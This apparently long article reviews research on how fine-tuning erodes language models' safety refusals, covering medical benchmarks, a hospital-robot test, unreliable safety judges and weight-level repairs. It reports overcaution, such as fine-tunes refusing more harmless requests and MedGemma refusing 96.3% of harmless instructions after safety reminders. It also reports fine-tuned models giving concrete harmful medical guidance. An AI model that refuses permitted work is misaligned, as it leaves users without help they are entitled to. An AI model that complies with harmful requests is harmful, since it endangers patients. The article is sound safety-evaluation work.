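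Average safety in the Qwen group rose by 0.7 points, but this combines a large loss in a programming model with a larger gain in a tool-use model. The tool-use model also answered far fewer harmless requests, so it seems to have become more reluctant in general. All four Qwen fine-tunes refused more harmless requests than the original model, by 20.1 points on average. DynaGuard's result means little because its maker trained it to judge text rather than to answer people.

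Results were no more uniform in two groups with fewer but larger models. Four fine-tunes of Llama-3.1-8B gained 1.4 safety points on average and lost 8.4 cyber points. Four fine-tunes of Qwen3.5-27B lost 2.3 safety points and almost no cyber points.

### Worse than tossing coins

Small differences in the audit's results are not very reliable, because its three judges rarely all agreed. The judges were language models that each gave every response one of two labels, such as "refusal" or "accept", and the majority label was used. In a check of about 276,000 responses, all three agreed on 22.4%, compared with the 25% expected if they had chosen labels at random. Judges that favor opposite labels can agree less often than chance without being random, but a majority vote among them mostly reflects which label the third judge favors.

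Some of the scores are also hard to believe. The Llama instruct model scored 55.8 on safety and 27.4 on harmless requests, which would mean it resisted 56% of the harmful requests and refused 73% of the harmless ones. The Abliterated model, whose maker had edited it to refuse less, lost only 1.9 safety points. Either the edit had little effect or the test couldn't detect it.

Han and Takahashi also gave every model the same system prompt, an instruction to refuse unsafe requests, so a developer who leaves it out might see larger losses. They say their percentage-point figures show direction rather than exact size, which seems right. Sushi-Coder's loss of 13.5 points is probably real, but the true figure behind the 0.9-point average for the five Llama models could easily be zero.

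### Medical fine-tunes that disagree

Models are often fine-tuned for medicine, where losing refusals is dangerous. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) introduces MedHarm, a test of 1,100 medical questions that call for refusal or caution. Language models drafted the questions and people rewrote them. The questions cover ten subjects, including overdoses, covert poisoning and drug interactions, and many sound like something a doctor or student might ask. GPT-5 judged whether each response was unsafe and whether it contained concrete, usable guidance for doing harm.

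| Model | Unsafe responses | Concrete harmful guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.6% | 1.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-Medical-Finetuned | 4.8% | 4.0% |
| Llama3.1-Aloe-Beta-8B | 23.9% | 19.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-UltraMedical | 61.2% | 47.5% |

All three medical models did worse than Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but by very different amounts. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave unsafe responses to about 18 of the 1,100 questions, the safest medical model to about 53, and UltraMedical to about 673. Judging error could not plausibly account for a gap as large as UltraMedical's.

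The cause of the gap is less certain than the gap itself. Li and colleagues present UltraMedical as the clearest case of damage from fine-tuning, which is correct only if its makers started from the instruct model. If they started from the base model, they left out safety tuning rather than destroying it. Judging by its name, the model with the 4.8% rate was built from the instruct version, and it stayed fairly safe. The distinction hardly matters to a hospital choosing between the two models, but it affects what the result shows about fine-tuning.

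A second study found the opposite for UltraMedical. Nakao and Takemoto (2026), in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, had 72 models control a simulated hospital robot. They gave each model 270 harmful instructions, such as ignoring an emergency alarm or giving one patient another's medication. They used GPT-5.4 to label a response a violation if it broke at least one of the American Medical Association's principles of ethics.

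Fourteen of the models were medical fine-tunes, and the researchers paired each with a general-purpose counterpart. The medical model was safer in seven pairs. On average, the medical models' violation rate was 3.4 points lower, which could easily be chance (p = 0.45). The UltraMedical models were consistently safer than their counterparts, while the Aloe models were less safe, as they also were on MedHarm.

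Both studies included an UltraMedical model built on Llama 3.1, but they may not have used the same checkpoint. Even if they did, the results could both be correct, because the starting rates of unsafe behavior were so different. On MedHarm, the original Llama gave almost no unsafe responses, so fine-tuning could make it much less safe but hardly any safer. In the robot test, every Llama model had a violation rate above 60%, which left plenty of room for improvement.

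The tasks differed too. MedHarm requires answers in prose, while the robot test requires short commands in a fixed format. Nakao and Takemoto point to earlier evidence that models refuse less reliably when writing in such formats, which would explain why Llama did so badly. A model trained heavily on medical questions might also be worse at writing robot commands, and a failed command can look like good behaviour. This last explanation is a guess that could be checked by reading UltraMedical's responses. MedHarm is more relevant to a developer building a medical chatbot, because its questions are much closer to what the product will receive.

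### When a wrong answer looks dangerous

Researchers at Canada's National Research Council found a case in which a fine-tuned model seemed to become dangerous because its answers had stopped making sense. For *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained four small Llama and Qwen models on five harmless datasets under four training settings, saving each model after each of five passes through the data. They then tested the saved models on 1,840 harmful requests from several benchmarks.

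Two of the datasets teach a model to answer with a single letter or word. Qwen models trained on them often answered the harmful requests this way too. Replying "B" to a question about weapons gives the user no help, but the judge, Meta's Llama Guard 3, marked many such answers as unsafe. Its training data probably contained nothing like them.

The researchers found these failures partly by measuring how predictable each response was to another language model:

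perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log p(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens))

N is the number of tokens in the response, and p is the probability that the other model (here GPT-2) gives each token. Perplexity is low for ordinary sentences and high for garbled text. In one Qwen model, the judge's harmfulness scores rose with perplexity, so a developer relying on them would have mistaken a broken model for an unsafe one.

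Judges can also disagree about sensible answers. Vishnubhotla and colleagues compared Llama Guard, which detects harmful content, with the SORRY-Bench judge, which checks whether the model complied with the request. The two measures disagreed on models trained on Alpaca, and the choice of benchmark could also change the conclusion.

An invented example shows how both judges could be right about the same model. The numbers are responses to 100 harmful requests.

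| | Refuses | Answers without harmful detail | Gives harmful detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 80 | 5 | 15 |
| After fine-tuning | 60 | 30 | 10 |

The model now answers 40 requests instead of 20, but gives 10 harmful answers instead of 15. It therefore got worse according to a judge that measures compliance, and better according to one that measures harmful content. Which result matters depends on whether the developer's policy forbids discussing these subjects or only giving dangerous detail.

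Measured safety also depends on the amount of training. On the four datasets with checkable answers, the models generally became less safe during the first one or two passes and then recovered. By the fifth pass, both 8-billion-parameter models were about as safe as before training, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen was safer, and only the smallest Llama was less safe on average. The final versions were usually the most accurate at their tasks, so a developer would keep them. Experiments that stop after a single pass, as Hawkins and colleagues' did, may therefore test some models when they are least safe. Part of the recovery might still come from models that had learned to answer everything briefly.

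### Downloads come without the filter

A downloaded model comes without its maker's filter. The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), a US organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, tested open-weight models in 2025 and found that many would produce antisemitic or dangerous material. Tests like this show how a model behaves before a developer adds any protection. If fine-tuning then removes the safety tuning, the model has no safeguard unless the developer adds one.

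The robot study offers a rough comparison, with a median violation rate of 23.7% for 26 proprietary models and 72.8% for 46 open-weight ones. Size and age explain part of this gap, since larger and newer open-weight models did better, and filters on the makers' servers may explain some of the rest. Nakao and Takemoto note that privacy rules often make it difficult for hospitals to send patient data to an outside company. Open-weight models are the easiest for hospitals to run themselves, despite their higher violation rate.

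A hospital can add a guard model, but further training can weaken guards too. Li and colleagues tested four guards on their medical questions. The guards blocked some unsafe responses, but not reliably, and they seldom led to safe advice.

### Keeping refusals during training

The simplest way to preserve safety is to mix safety examples into the new training data. For Bianchi and colleagues, a few hundred were enough to make models safer, but they started from base models that had no safety tuning to preserve. Qi, Zeng and colleagues tried this on safety-tuned models and recovered only part of the safety that further training had removed. Adding more examples can also make models refuse more harmless requests, as Bianchi and colleagues found.

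If safety tuning is fragile because it affects only the first few words, model makers could also extend it to later words. Qi, Panda and colleagues trained models to refuse even after starting a harmful response. In the invented example, suppose this lowers the chance of continuing to harmful content after a helpful opening from 95% to 40%. The same damage to the openings would then raise the harmful-response rate to 12.7% instead of 29.2%. The same researchers also proposed limiting how much fine-tuning can change the first few words. A company selling a fine-tuning service could require this limit, but nobody can require it of a person who has downloaded the weights.

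Several other methods restrict which changes training can make to the weights. Their published results are hard to compare, so a developer can't easily use them to choose a method. Vishnubhotla and colleagues point out that two well-known methods, SafeLoRA and SaLoRA, were tested with different trained layers, training settings, harmful questions and judges.

### Repairing a finished model

A company that downloads somebody else's fine-tune can try to repair it. Han and Takahashi compared three repairs that need no further training. SafetyLock adjusts the model's internal activity while it runs, and RESTA adds a stored set of changes to the weights. Their own method, the Safety Direction Adapter, is a small patch that they compute once from the instruct model and attach to any fine-tune in the same family. The table gives the mean change for the eight Llama models, including the base model.

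| Repair | Safety | Cyber | Harmless requests | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyLock | +5.8 | +4.6 | −13.8 | −6.2 |
| RESTA | +5.9 | +2.2 | +1.6 | −0.5 |
| Safety Direction Adapter | +8.5 | +2.9 | −2.1 | 0.0 |

SafetyLock bought its safety by making the models much less useful. The other two improved the average of all four scores equally, by 2.3 points, and the adapter gained more on safety while RESTA did better on harmless requests. Han and Takahashi express their safety gain as a share of the loss:

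recovery = 100 × gain from the repair ÷ loss from fine-tuning = 100 × 8.5 ÷ 4.9 = 173%

A figure above 100% means that the repaired models scored higher on average than the original instruct model.

The comparison favours the adapter because Han and Takahashi computed it from other prompts in the same 15 benchmarks, while the other two repairs relied on data from their own developers. The gain also depends on the judge. When they rescored a slightly smaller set of the Llama models with one judge at a time, safety rose by 12.1 points with the Qwen judge and fell by 0.1 points with each of the other two. They didn't test any of the repairs against attackers who adapt.

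The average also does not show that three of the eight Llama models scored lower overall with the patch than without it. One of them, Vikhr-Instruct, was already safer than the original before the patch. On the larger Qwen models, the patch raised safety by 5.6 points but lowered the score on harmless requests by 7.6. Han and Takahashi warn that someone could also use such a patch to weaken the refusals it is meant to restore, and they plan to control its release.

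Adding a safety reminder to the prompt takes even less work. For the 17 models with the highest violation rates, Nakao and Takemoto added reminders to be a responsible AI to both the system prompt and the user's instruction. The mean violation rate fell from 90.1% to 84.6%. But one medical model, MedGemma 4B, went from refusing 7.0% of harmless instructions to refusing 96.3%, which would make it useless as a robot's controller. The reminders had no consistent effect on false refusals in the other models, so a developer would not have predicted this without a test.

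### Testing again after training

Since a repair can help one model and harm a closely related one, the developer has to test the model it will release, and no substitute has worked so far. Han and Takahashi found that safety notes in a model's documentation were a poor guide to its scores. They also compared each fine-tune's internal representation of refusal with that of the instruct model, which is much quicker than running 15 benchmarks. Among the 12 small models, a closer match went with a smaller overall loss, but only weakly (the rank correlation was −0.23, where −1 would be a perfect relationship and 0 none).

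The smaller the loss of safety a developer wants to detect, the more requests the test needs. Ten harmful requests would almost certainly reveal a difference as large as the one between Llama's 1.6% and UltraMedical's 61.2%. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1.6% to 4.8% by the usual statistical standard, a developer would need to send about 470 requests to each model. Most small companies could afford that, because public benchmarks supply the requests and a language model can do the first round of judging.

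The developer should also send harmless requests from its own field, since every Qwen fine-tune in the NICT audit refused more of them than the original did. Someone should also read a sample of the responses, since a few minutes would be enough to notice a model that answers every question with a single letter.
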